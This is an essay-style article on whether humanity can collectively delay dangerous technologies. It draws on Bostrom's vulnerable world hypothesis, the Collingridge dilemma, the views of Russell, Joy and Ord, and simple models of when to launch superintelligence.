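# The world's lack of a way to decide whether to delay a dangerous technology

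## The argument and its terms

Debates about dangerous technology are often about whether to build it now or wait until people understand it better. A company or a government can decide this for itself. It is much less clear whether humanity as a whole can, and since the 1940s a number of philosophers, scientists and engineers have worried that it cannot. They first had nuclear weapons in mind, then engineered germs and self-replicating machines, and more recently artificial intelligence (AI).

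In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about machines far more intelligent than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that before the prospect of such machines, "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb" (quoted in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*). A sensible child would put the bomb down, back out of the room and find an adult. This advice is hard to follow because, as Katja Grace (2015) notes in *Superintelligence 29*, a summary of the chapter, a large group of children hold triggers to the bomb. If one child lets go of a trigger, the room is about as dangerous as before. There is also no adult in sight. Bostrom advised working first on problems with a deadline, such as how to make these machines safe, and leaving for later the parts of mathematics and philosophy that can wait.

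Spelled out, the image becomes an argument with four premises:

1. Some technologies could do harm that nobody can correct afterwards.
2. For such a technology, waiting can be better than going ahead, because people would grow wiser in the meantime.
3. A delay works only if every actor capable of building the technology observes it, and the actors will not do so separately.
4. No institution can make that decision for all of them and keep it.

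The conclusion is that nobody decides. The technology arrives when some company, army or laboratory finishes it, and the outcome follows by default.

Premise 1 is about the limits of trial and error. Stanford Magazine's *Wisdom Gap* (2012) argues that for 99.9 percent of human history people could wait for direct evidence of a mistake and then correct it, and that even after the world wars humanity was still able to learn from them. Nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that ended the species. Bostrom later generalised the worry as the vulnerable world hypothesis, according to which continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

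"Wiser", in premise 2, can mean that people learn more about the hazard, judge better what is worth wanting, or build institutions able to act on both. Ten years of waiting could teach people a lot about the hazard without improving their judgment or their institutions. Some writers extend this hope much further, to a "long reflection" in which humanity, once the gravest risks are under control, works out what to do with its future before taking any irreversible step.

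Premises 3 and 4 are enough to show that nobody decides whether to delay a dangerous technology. The other two explain why that matters, since some things that nobody decides, such as how clothing fashions change, do little harm.

### Three missing things

Premise 4 is the least precise of the four, since almost anything can count as an institution. It is easier to test when split into three things the world would need to be able to delay a technology: an agreed aim, a body entitled to decide, and the means to enforce its decision.

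Suppose several owners in an old building with twelve flats want to knock down an inside wall, but nobody knows which walls carry the floors above. A survey would take six months, so the obvious course is to wait for it.

Deciding whether to delay a dangerous technology requires an agreed aim, a body entitled to decide, and the means to enforce its decision. The owners of a shared building could lack any of these when deciding whether to delay work that might weaken it. They lack an aim until they settle what they are trying to protect and how sure they need to be. If one owner wants above all for the building to stand, another would accept a small risk for a large kitchen, and a third has to sell by spring, the same survey will reassure one of them and alarm another. They lack a body entitled to decide if no meeting's vote binds owners who stayed away or voted against. Even an owners' association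 with the legal right to refuse the work lacks the means to prevent it if nobody would notice an owner starting anyway and no penalty would follow.

A weakness in any one of the three is enough to bring the ceiling down, however strong the other two are. Even if all the owners agree about safety, the building can collapse because one of them was sure that his supporting wall was only plaster.

### Delay, moratorium, pacing, relinquishment

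*Delaying* means postponing something for a time, intending to decide again later, as owners do when they leave their walls alone until the survey arrives. A *moratorium* is a declared delay, voluntary or binding, that covers a stated activity. The owners would declare one by pinning up a hallway notice that forbids work on inside walls before the first of June. *Pacing* means slowing down without stopping, so that safety work and public decisions can keep up. The owners might take down one wall at a time and have an engineer check the ceiling after each. *Relinquishment* means giving something up for good, so the owners would leave the walls in place whatever the survey finds.

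People often use "relinquish", "delay" and "pace" interchangeably, but each requires a different kind of agreement. To relinquish a technology, people must agree that it will never be worth its danger. That is hard to agree on, though once they agree, they only have to keep to it. A delay requires a weaker judgement, but someone must still have the authority to decide what happens when it ends. Pacing avoids the dispute over whether to stop, but requires someone to keep judging how fast is too fast, perhaps for decades.

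Premise 2 also supports some of these policies better than others. If people would grow wiser by waiting, they have a reason to wait but not yet a reason to give the technology up forever, since their wiser successors might want it.

### Power and wisdom, from Russell to Ord

Premise 2 draws on an older comparison between how fast human power grows and how slowly human wisdom does. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell made this comparison in a lecture to the Royal Society of Medicine in London in November 1949, which later became the closing chapter of *The Impact of Science on Society* (Russell, 1953). He described a "race between human skill as to means and human folly as to ends." He thought the species had survived so far through ignorance and incompetence, and that science was removing that protection. His historical example was agriculture, a great technical advance that people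 used to establish slavery and absolute monarchy and to wage large wars. He thought it had probably added to human misery on balance.

Russell's remedy was world government. He expected it to come from whichever of the two great powers, the United States or the Soviet Union, gained the upper hand, and to rest on force in some regions at first. Until then he could suggest only that people somehow prevent an explosion "and hope that time may bring wisdom." This is premise 2 without any account of how time would bring wisdom. He came closer to giving one in a separate essay, *Knowledge and Wisdom*. There he describes wisdom as partly a sense of proportion, the ability to give every important factor in a problem its due weight, and partly an escape from "the tyranny of the here and now." Specialists can easily lack it. A medical researcher who saves millions of infants, for example, may never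 have considered whether there will be food for them. Russell believed that schools could teach wisdom, at least to some degree. On that view, a delay is worth little unless somebody uses the time to teach it.

In *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) attributed the problem to a shortage of room, not to a shortage of wisdom as Russell did. Von Neumann had helped to build the hydrogen bomb and joined the US Atomic Energy Commission. He wrote that the world had become "both undersized and underorganized." For almost two centuries industry had spread into new territory and larger political units, and this expansion had absorbed the strains that industry caused. By 1955 the effects of technology were approaching a global scale, and there was nowhere left to expand.

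Von Neumann did not think that stopping particular technologies would help, and anyone who does must still answer his reasons. He argued that the sciences are so intertwined that, in the long run, only a halt to all technical progress would suppress any one branch. Useful and harmful techniques are also closely related. Governments that try to separate military science from open science succeed for perhaps five years, whereas a ban on a dangerous technology would have to last. Each country would also gain by cheating, since the forbidden technique might win a war, so the ban would have to cover the whole world. An authority strong enough to enforce it everywhere could exist only if the conflicts between nations had already ended, and then the ban would hardly be needed. He would have preferred to abolish war, but doubted that people would manage it. He thought they would instead have to rely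 on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions," new political forms, and patience, flexibility and intelligence. His forecasts were uneven. He already suspected that burning coal and oil had warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, but he also expected deliberate control of the climate within a few decades.

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote bluntly in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that a species that accumulates only power and not wisdom will destroy itself. In the next sentence, which the quotation site Quotewise reproduces, he wrote that if humans exist in the distant future, it will be because "we will have changed our institutions and ourselves." Elsewhere in the book he imagined many planets on which some species discovers science. A few of these civilizations set limits on what may be done, though he did not say in that passage who sets them, and survive "the time of perils," while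 others perish.

Six years later Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted Sagan's passage about planets at length in a magazine essay that went further than any of these writers towards giving up technologies. Joy (2000), in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule). He argued that a bomb goes off only once, while the products of these technologies could copy themselves, so an engineered germ or a tiny replicating machine might spread from a single accident. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, while the new technologies might in time require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Companies were also developing them for profit, so no government laboratory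 controlled access to them.

Joy considered solutions that others had proposed. Settling other planets would abandon most of humanity, and the danger might follow the settlers. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested a defensive shield of tiny machines that would act as a sort of immune system for the living world. Joy replied that such a shield could attack what it was guarding, as immune systems sometimes do. The only realistic course he saw left was relinquishment: "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous," which for him meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

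Joy's evidence that this could work was the American decision to abandon biological weapons alone and without conditions. As he tells it, the decision was sound self-interest, because such weapons take enormous effort to invent but very little to copy, so a country that invents them is arming its future enemies. Treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed. But he admitted that his own case was harder. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work in ordinary commercial laboratories and on computer networks, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets. Scientists would need an oath of conduct and the courage to report their colleagues. These differences weaken the precedent a good deal, as does commercial demand. Few people lose money when an army gives up anthrax, while genetic engineering has paying customers and patients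 waiting. Joy also thought molecular assemblers quite likely by 2020, but they had not been developed by then.

Joy summarized the world's position as "no plan, no control, no brakes", which matches the three missing things fairly closely. On the aim, he wished that humanity could agree on what it wanted and where it was headed, because it would then know what to relinquish. On the means, he suggested inspection and the oath. He named no body to decide which knowledge is too dangerous, and his immediate proposal was a wider discussion through the Aspen Institute and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

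The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure...*, took the comparison from Sagan and put numbers on it. Humans have lived through about 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes had carried even a 1 percent chance of extinction per century, the odds of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion (0.99 to the power of 2,000), so the natural risk must be far below 1 percent. Ord puts the risk for the present century, most of it from human technology, at about one in six. If that rate persisted, the chance of surviving four centuries would be slightly under a half. Ord makes clear that the one in six is his personal judgement, because the risk can't be measured by experiment.

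Ord's remedy is milder than Joy's. He wants humanity to reduce the risk and then commit to keeping it low, by governing technology better and by making civilization as a whole more patient and prudent. He compares humanity to an adolescent who stakes the rest of his life on the next few hours. He still wants technology to advance, because he thinks that without further technology humanity would probably achieve less than 1 percent of what it could. Many of the people who called in 2026 for slowing AI development reason similarly.

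### Where the critics disagree

Critics attack different parts of the argument. Some reject premise 1, or at least its urgency. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in an interview that Grace reprints that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He conceded that the danger might be real in hundreds or thousands of years. He based his confidence on the systems of about 2015, which needed far more text than any person could read and still translated worse than people did. Danny Hillis, the computer designer whom Joy consulted over dinner, was calm for another reason. He said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

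Critics of premise 2 point to the benefits lost by waiting. Joy cites a 1999 newspaper column by Gregg Easterbrook, whose headline predicted rice with built-in vitamin A "unless the Luddites win", and Joy agreed that the rice was probably a good thing. Drexler also belongs among these critics, since anyone who expects defences to keep pace with dangers has less reason to delay and may want the defensive technology sooner.

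Joy's example of biological weapons counts against premise 3, even though he shared the alarm behind the argument. If stopping alone makes a country safer, then at least some actors will hold back without a world body asking them to. The treaties that followed also encourage people who doubt premise 4 and think existing diplomacy can work, if slowly.

Others agree that no institution can decide for everyone but deny that disaster follows. Trevor Curnow (2002), in *Bertrand Russell, 'Has Man a Future?'*, discusses Russell's 1961 claim that a catastrophic nuclear war was highly likely within ten years unless something radical was done. Curnow observes that nothing radical was done and the war did not happen. This could have been luck, so it doesn't show how large the danger was, but it is evidence against Russell's confidence. Some people accept all four premises and still prefer the present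 disorder to a body able to stop any technology anywhere, because such a body would need great power over everyone. Ord, who wants stronger safeguards, lists a worldwide tyranny that uses surveillance to make itself permanent among the ways humanity could lose its future.

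## Technologies whose harm could not be corrected afterwards

Trial and error worked, though slowly, for car exhaust. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, as the law professor Edward Parson recalls in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Premise 1 concerns technologies for which trial and error would fail, because too few people would be left to repair the damage or because nobody could undo the invention.

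Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do some harm or are mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Inventions have ruined civilizations other than the inventors' own, as when European ships and weapons devastated many of the peoples of the Americas. Nobody has yet drawn a ball that is black for humanity as a whole, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees little sign of careful policy. A drawn ball can't be put back, because people still know how to make a weapon after a government stops making it.

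### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine." Szilard was so annoyed that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb that uses one turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made the bomb with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

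Szilard would try secrecy first. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret, and if he didn't tell them, few would listen. The real Szilard did persuade some colleagues to hold back papers on fission, but others wanted to see their work in print or thought openness sacred. Secrecy would only have delayed the discovery, because as physics advanced, any inventive student could have worked out the method.

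The hypothetical Szilard goes to the government, as the real one did with Albert Einstein's help. Suppose President Roosevelt then bans nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. He can't explain the ban in detail without revealing the secret, so the physics students he has thrown out try to guess it. Some guess right and tell their friends to impress them. Someone who thinks the ban is wrong publishes the answer. Something similar happened in the late 1970s, when the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Even if every American kept quiet, physicists abroad would discover the secret themselves.

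The remaining option is to confiscate the materials. The public would probably support this after nuclear explosions had destroyed a few cities. But civilization can't do without metal, pieces of glass would remain scattered around for a long time, and some people would hide their batteries. The police would have to raid homes constantly and punish possession brutally, perhaps with execution on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more. The danger would return if the survivors ever rebuilt their glassworks and power stations.

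Once Szilard has had his idea on the walk, a delay would help little, because it would have had to start before anyone knew which technology to delay.

The nuclear bomb was hard to build mainly because it required plutonium or enriched uranium. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen estimates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost roughly $50,000 as wholesale electricity. If some other process had released that energy without those materials, the main obstacle to building a bomb would have disappeared.

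### The vulnerable world hypothesis

As far as anyone knows, easy nukes are impossible. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball all the same. Its exact wording sets two conditions under which devastation at some point becomes extremely likely: that "technological development continues", and that civilization does not sufficiently leave the "semi-anarchic default condition." Bostrom uses this last phrase for the present world order, which he defines by three features:

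- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, particularly when countries believe that their vital security is at stake.
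- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts more than a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World output fell by 15 percent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

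Most people would survive a catastrophe of that size and could learn from it. Bostrom chose that threshold because he was asking how bad the default outcome must be before people would accept the far stronger policing and world governance that he discusses as remedies. He also defines a stricter version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe. But survivors can understand a mistake and still be unable to correct it. In the easy nukes scenario, everyone would know what went wrong after the first few cities were destroyed, but people could still make the weapons from batteries and glass.

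Premise 1 is also weaker than the hypothesis. Bostrom's black ball makes devastation extremely likely, so a technology with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would not qualify, though most people would probably want to wait before building it. Someone could therefore reject the hypothesis and accept the premise. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false.

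### Who would have to wait

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls into four types, and a delay would have to bind very different people in each.

Easy nukes are the model for Type 1, in which individuals or small groups become able to cause mass destruction. Whether a weapon is too easy to make depends on how much damage it can do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same five people could make a germ that kills billions, civilization would probably be gone within a few years, since only one such group in the world would have to succeed.

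A delay could work against a Type 1 technology before its discovery, if every laboratory able to make it held off. Once the recipe is out, practically everyone on Earth would have to hold off, and partial compliance would help surprisingly little. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would use such a technology destructively, would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many of these people it would take to devastate the world. If that number could fall anywhere across three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely, halving the supply of such people would change the outcome only about one time in ten or twenty. A delay may still be possible soon after the discovery, because a new technique might need special equipment and training for its first several years. During that time, only the biologists in one kind of laboratory,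 for example, would have to hold off.

Type 2a involves a few powerful actors with strong reasons to use a technology destructively. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike." By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each hit back after a surprise nuclear attack, partly because missile submarines were so hard to find. If navies could track submarines easily, if one explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider area, and if nobody could detect a missile launch, the side that struck first would suffer fairly little damage. Fear of being struck first could then be enough to start a war. Delaying submarine-tracking technology would help a great deal, and perhaps only two governments would have to agree. But each would have a strong reason to cheat, because a government that delayed alone might be attacked.

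In a Type 2b case, a great many people each do a little of the damage. An example would be a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, with the planet heading for 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. No single driver would do much harm, and each would have a reason to drive. Delaying the spread of engines would help even if some people cheated, because the gas takes time to build up and governments can fine polluters afterwards. But the delay would have to cover most of the world's large economies. Appeals to conscience would achieve little. Bostrom suspects that saving less than 1 percent of a person's income might be enough to tempt half of humanity into an act that ruins everyone.

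A Type 0 technology has a hidden flaw, and even perfectly coordinated people would go ahead with it because they would expect it to do more good than harm. In Bostrom's example, a physics experiment sets off a process that turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and consider the chance negligible, but an analysis can contain a mistake. In 1954 the scientists behind Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, expected a 6-megaton explosion and got 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. A delay would help if somebody used it to find the mistake, and very few people would have to comply with it. When physicists argued over whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth, Parson notes, only two facilities could run the experiments in question, one on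 Long Island and one near Geneva. But nobody would see a reason to ask for a delay, and caution by the first experimenter would achieve little if later ones were careless.

In Bostrom's paper, the clearest case for a delay falls between Type 0 and Type 2a. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the scientists on the American bomb project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, proved them right. If they had instead found a 1 percent chance of ending all life on Earth, and had known that ten more years of study would settle the matter, the project's leaders would presumably have wanted all of humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler wouldn't wait, and they might well have gone ahead despite knowing the risk, the remedy and the length of the delay needed.

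Bostrom notes in a footnote that, according to Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg may have discussed a runaway chain reaction with Hitler, and that this may have reduced Hitler's interest in the bomb. If so, the rival the Americans feared was more cautious than they had reason to think, and they had no way to find out.

### The Collingridge dilemma

To delay a technology before its danger is clear, someone has to decide without good evidence. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), with ordinary technologies in mind. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Audley Genus and Andy Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma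 of control*, 2018).

The philosopher Marvin Croy discusses Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 carmakers could easily have changed the design, but nobody could foresee the smog or the lead in the petrol. By the time these problems were obvious, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing those things too.

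Delaying a technology keeps it at an early stage, when it is easier to change, but doesn't necessarily teach people what its effects will be. People learned what cars do to cities by using cars, so a ten-year ban from 1908 would have left people in 1918 still free to choose but knowing little more about those effects. When the effects depend on how people use a technology, introducing it gradually would teach them more than stopping it completely. When the danger is a matter of physics, as with Teller's question about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, people can learn a lot by calculation while they wait.

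Collingridge doubted that prediction could resolve the dilemma, so he advised people to assume that they would make mistakes, and to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. In practice this means favouring many small installations over a few enormous ones and keeping alternatives available. Taken strictly, his advice rules out any technology that might be a black ball, since no mistake is harder to correct. But Croy points out that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of which mistakes are likely. If prediction were as hopeless in 1908 as Collingridge thought, nobody could have worked out what monitoring the air would be worth either. Croy thinks foresight is a matter of degree. The electric car was new in 1990, for instance, yet people could forecast its effects far better than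 anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car.

Parson also treats the dilemma as a real tension that people can often manage. New technologies frequently do harm in familiar ways, by emitting pollutants that chemists already understand. Collingridge saw nuclear power as the worst case, but Parson thinks its safety record is remarkably good. He cites a projection of about 4,000 early cancer deaths from the Chernobyl disaster, and an estimate that pollution from American coal power killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Engineers could not reliably calculate the risks of reactors, but everyone dreaded an accident, so they built in many layers of protection. This is good evidence that people can take precautions before they fully understand a danger.

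Parson's survey is weaker evidence about black balls. He warns that a few decades with a low death toll may be too short a test of very rare disasters. He also says that catching up late counts as success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", with no sudden collapse and no irreversible harm. The hardest cases in his survey are products already in wide use when scientists discover a new way they do harm, such as chlorofluorocarbons, the industrial chemicals that turned out to destroy the ozone layer. For high-stakes technologies he would therefore accept early restrictions, even on research, if regulators could tighten or loosen them as they learned more.

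Governments face the same choice over AI. Acting early may lock in poor rules, while waiting for fuller evidence may leave people exposed to harm. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) describes this problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues against waiting too long. It says it is uncertain whether the people who predict the most extreme risks are right, but that if they are, inaction would be extremely harmful. It also warns that the chance to set up effective rules may not last indefinitely.

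### Doubts about the hypothesis

Bostrom has no direct evidence of a black ball, and could hardly have any. In a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the world was growing more vulnerable at all. He had not yet seen anyone produce data showing that small groups could do more and more damage with bombs, germs and computer hacking, as many people in the technology industry were saying. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly's remark that a person working alone can't kill more people now than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose index of weapon lethality rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon came out about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

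These figures are evidence against a gradual slide towards easy nukes. They are weaker evidence against a sudden jump, and the hypothesis requires only one. A graph of the power of explosives up to 1938 would have shown no sign of nuclear fission. At the end of the Second World War Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said that the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives", as Nielsen recalls. The figures also cover individuals, not states, whose destructive power undoubtedly grew, to some 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986.

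Hanson also warned, in the lawyers' phrase, that "bad cases make bad law." He argued that extreme and unlikely scenarios are poor guides to policy because it is so hard to weigh those that call for more governance against those that call for less. The warning applies to delay too. People can imagine almost any line of research leading to a catastrophic technology, and can just as easily imagine it leading to a cure that a delay would hold up. To justify delaying a particular technology, they need some reason to suspect that technology, beyond the general possibility that research will produce something terrible.

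In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that the condition "technological development continues" is ambiguous, so devastation would not strictly follow from it even if everything else in the hypothesis held. Bostrom mostly treats invention as a blind draw from an urn, but people could also steer development around the dangerous parts. Ćirković wants researchers to map the possible technologies and how each depends on the others, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that they can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to taking a broken car to a mechanic, who knows which parts tend to fail, while an owner who can't tell one part from another may despair of repairing it.

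Ćirković is right that Bostrom's hypothesis leaves out steering research away from dangerous technologies, though Bostrom had gone some way towards the idea. He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn, and suggests that their textures might hint at their colour, which stands for how harmful they are. He also recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. A map of the dangerous areas would make it much easier to decide what to delay. But it would also show the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to destroy civilisation, where to look, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself spread dangerous information. Keeping every laboratory in the world out of a dangerous area would also take a good deal of the global coordination that is missing in what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic condition.

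Nielsen offers the "Friendly World Hypothesis" as a rival to Bostrom's. It is roughly the idea that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is. Many positions lie between the two. Nielsen believed the friendly version for most of his life and has come to doubt it, though he admits that nobody can test either hypothesis in the usual way. If a cheap invention wiped everyone out, that would refute the friendly version too late to help, and it still would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable.

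People can ask how plausible such surprises are. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one and would find the idea absurd. But burning magnesium is hot enough to pull oxygen out of carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, any of them could set fire to the sand, and the fire would spread until it had consumed everything in its path. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the story is still a useful answer to the argument that an easy catastrophe would already have happened by accident. Very few of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, while people who understand what they are doing can make the dangerous ones deliberately.

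Nielsen also points out that a technology's danger depends on what surrounds it. Fire does less damage in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant materials, and whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can fight it. A technology that would devastate civilization in one century might therefore do less harm in the next. Bostrom accepts part of this, since he says a period of vulnerability can end when people develop an affordable defence. But he doubts that a defence always exists, and suggests that nuclear weapons may be a case where it doesn't. Defences also have to arrive in time, because a vaccine that comes a year after the germ can't help people who have already died. The need for defences is therefore a reason to delay a dangerous technology until its defence is ready, and a reason against delaying all technologies at once, which would delay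 the defence too.

*Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (David Manheim, 2018) describes a danger that delaying any single technology would not prevent. Its "Fragile World Hypothesis" is that a certain kind of complexity can itself be a source of risk. For example, electricity grids, banks and food supplies might each be safe enough alone but still cause one another to fail.

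## When waiting is worth its cost

While people wait for a technology to become safer, they go without its benefits, and some other disaster may strike before those benefits arrive. Premise 2 is that waiting can still be better than going ahead. Simple arithmetic shows how much safer the technology has to become for that to be true.

### A small model

The model below is a teaching device, far too simple to settle any real case. Going ahead now leads to catastrophe with probability p0, so it ends well with probability 1 − p0. Waiting T years lowers the danger to pT. But each year of waiting carries a risk h that an unrelated catastrophe comes first, and loses a share c of the technology's benefits. Waiting is better if

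(1 − pT)(1 − h)^T(1 − c)^T > 1 − p0

Suppose the danger is 10 percent now and would be 5 percent after ten years. Going ahead now has a value of 0.90, and waiting has these values:

| Outside risk per year (h) | Benefits lost per year (c) | Value of waiting ten years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.92 | Wait |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.89 | Go ahead |
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.86 | Go ahead |

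Because the danger falls by only half a percentage point a year, waiting is worthwhile only if h and c together come to no more than about 0.54 percent a year. The limit is much higher when the danger is greater. If ten years of work would cut the danger from 50 percent to 25, waiting would be worthwhile even if h and c together came to almost 4 percent a year.

An h of 0.2 percent a year gives an 18 percent chance of catastrophe over a century. That is close to Ord's estimate of one in six for this century, though his figure includes the dangers of AI itself. An h of 0.5 percent a year gives 39 percent, so anyone who uses it must be very pessimistic about a world without the new technology.

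The outside risk counts against waiting only if the technology would end it. An advanced AI might prevent pandemics and wars, in which case each year without it leaves people exposed to them. An atomic bomb would not prevent plagues or asteroid impacts. In the imagined case of the 1942 bomb project, ten years of study would have removed the danger of igniting the atmosphere. Because h, the outside risk that the bomb would end, would have been close to zero, waiting would have been clearly better, provided that Germany waited too.

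The ten-year wait is also arbitrary. Waiting ten years is a mistake in the last row of the table, but a shorter wait could be worthwhile if most of the improvement in safety came early. Suppose the danger fell from 10 percent to 6 in the first year, then took nine more years to reach 5. Waiting only the first year would have a value of 0.93, which is better than going ahead at once. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, reached the general rule that one should wait until the yearly improvement in safety only just matches the yearly background risk. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

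### Whose benefits count

The size of c depends partly on a moral question. A c of 0.8 percent suits the view that only people alive today count, if the technology would save them from dying. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day. In a year of delay, about 62 million people, or nearly 0.8 percent of the world's population, would die before the technology arrived. A c of 0.1 percent suits someone who also counts future generations, for whom the technology would be almost as good if it arrived ten years late, but gives the living some extra weight. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live would use a c very close to zero.

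The classic argument for that last position starts with a calculation that seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) supposes that humanity could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. It assumes that the supercluster contains about 10^13 stars, each of which could support ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling it then means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10^29 if the inhabitants were minds running on computers.

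But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a minute share of what they could support, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the small model, this makes c about one in a billion, so only the outside risk h can make waiting a mistake.

The argument works only if it is a loss when someone who could have existed never does. Many people doubt this. They may think that morality is about making people's lives go well, and that nobody is worse off for never having been conceived. Bostrom also considered this "person-affecting" view in 2003. He thought its supporters would have to weigh people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe, and would therefore care much more about speed.

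### The interests of people alive today

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom works out that balance for superintelligence. He deliberately leaves future generations aside and does not present the result as a complete answer. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation may kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease will soon do so. A better surgeon might become available, but the patient could die first.

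The simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 percent. Both figures compare launching at once with never launching, so they are arguments against giving up superintelligence permanently, and someone could accept them and still want to delay it.

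To find the best delay, Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining danger each year. The launch date that gives people the longest average life is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

Here p0 is the danger at the start, r is the rate at which it shrinks, and m0 and m1 are a person's yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. He sets m0 at 2.5 percent and m1 at 0.07 percent. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

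Suppose safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining danger each year. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, it is best to launch at once if the danger starts at 5 percent, wait eight months if it starts at 20 percent, and wait more than nine years if it starts at 50 percent. In the 50 percent case, faster safety work shortens the wait. If it removed 90 percent of the remaining danger each year, nearly all the danger would be gone in under two years. Very slow work also shortens the wait. If it removed only 1 percent a year, it would be best to launch at once because waiting would barely reduce the danger.

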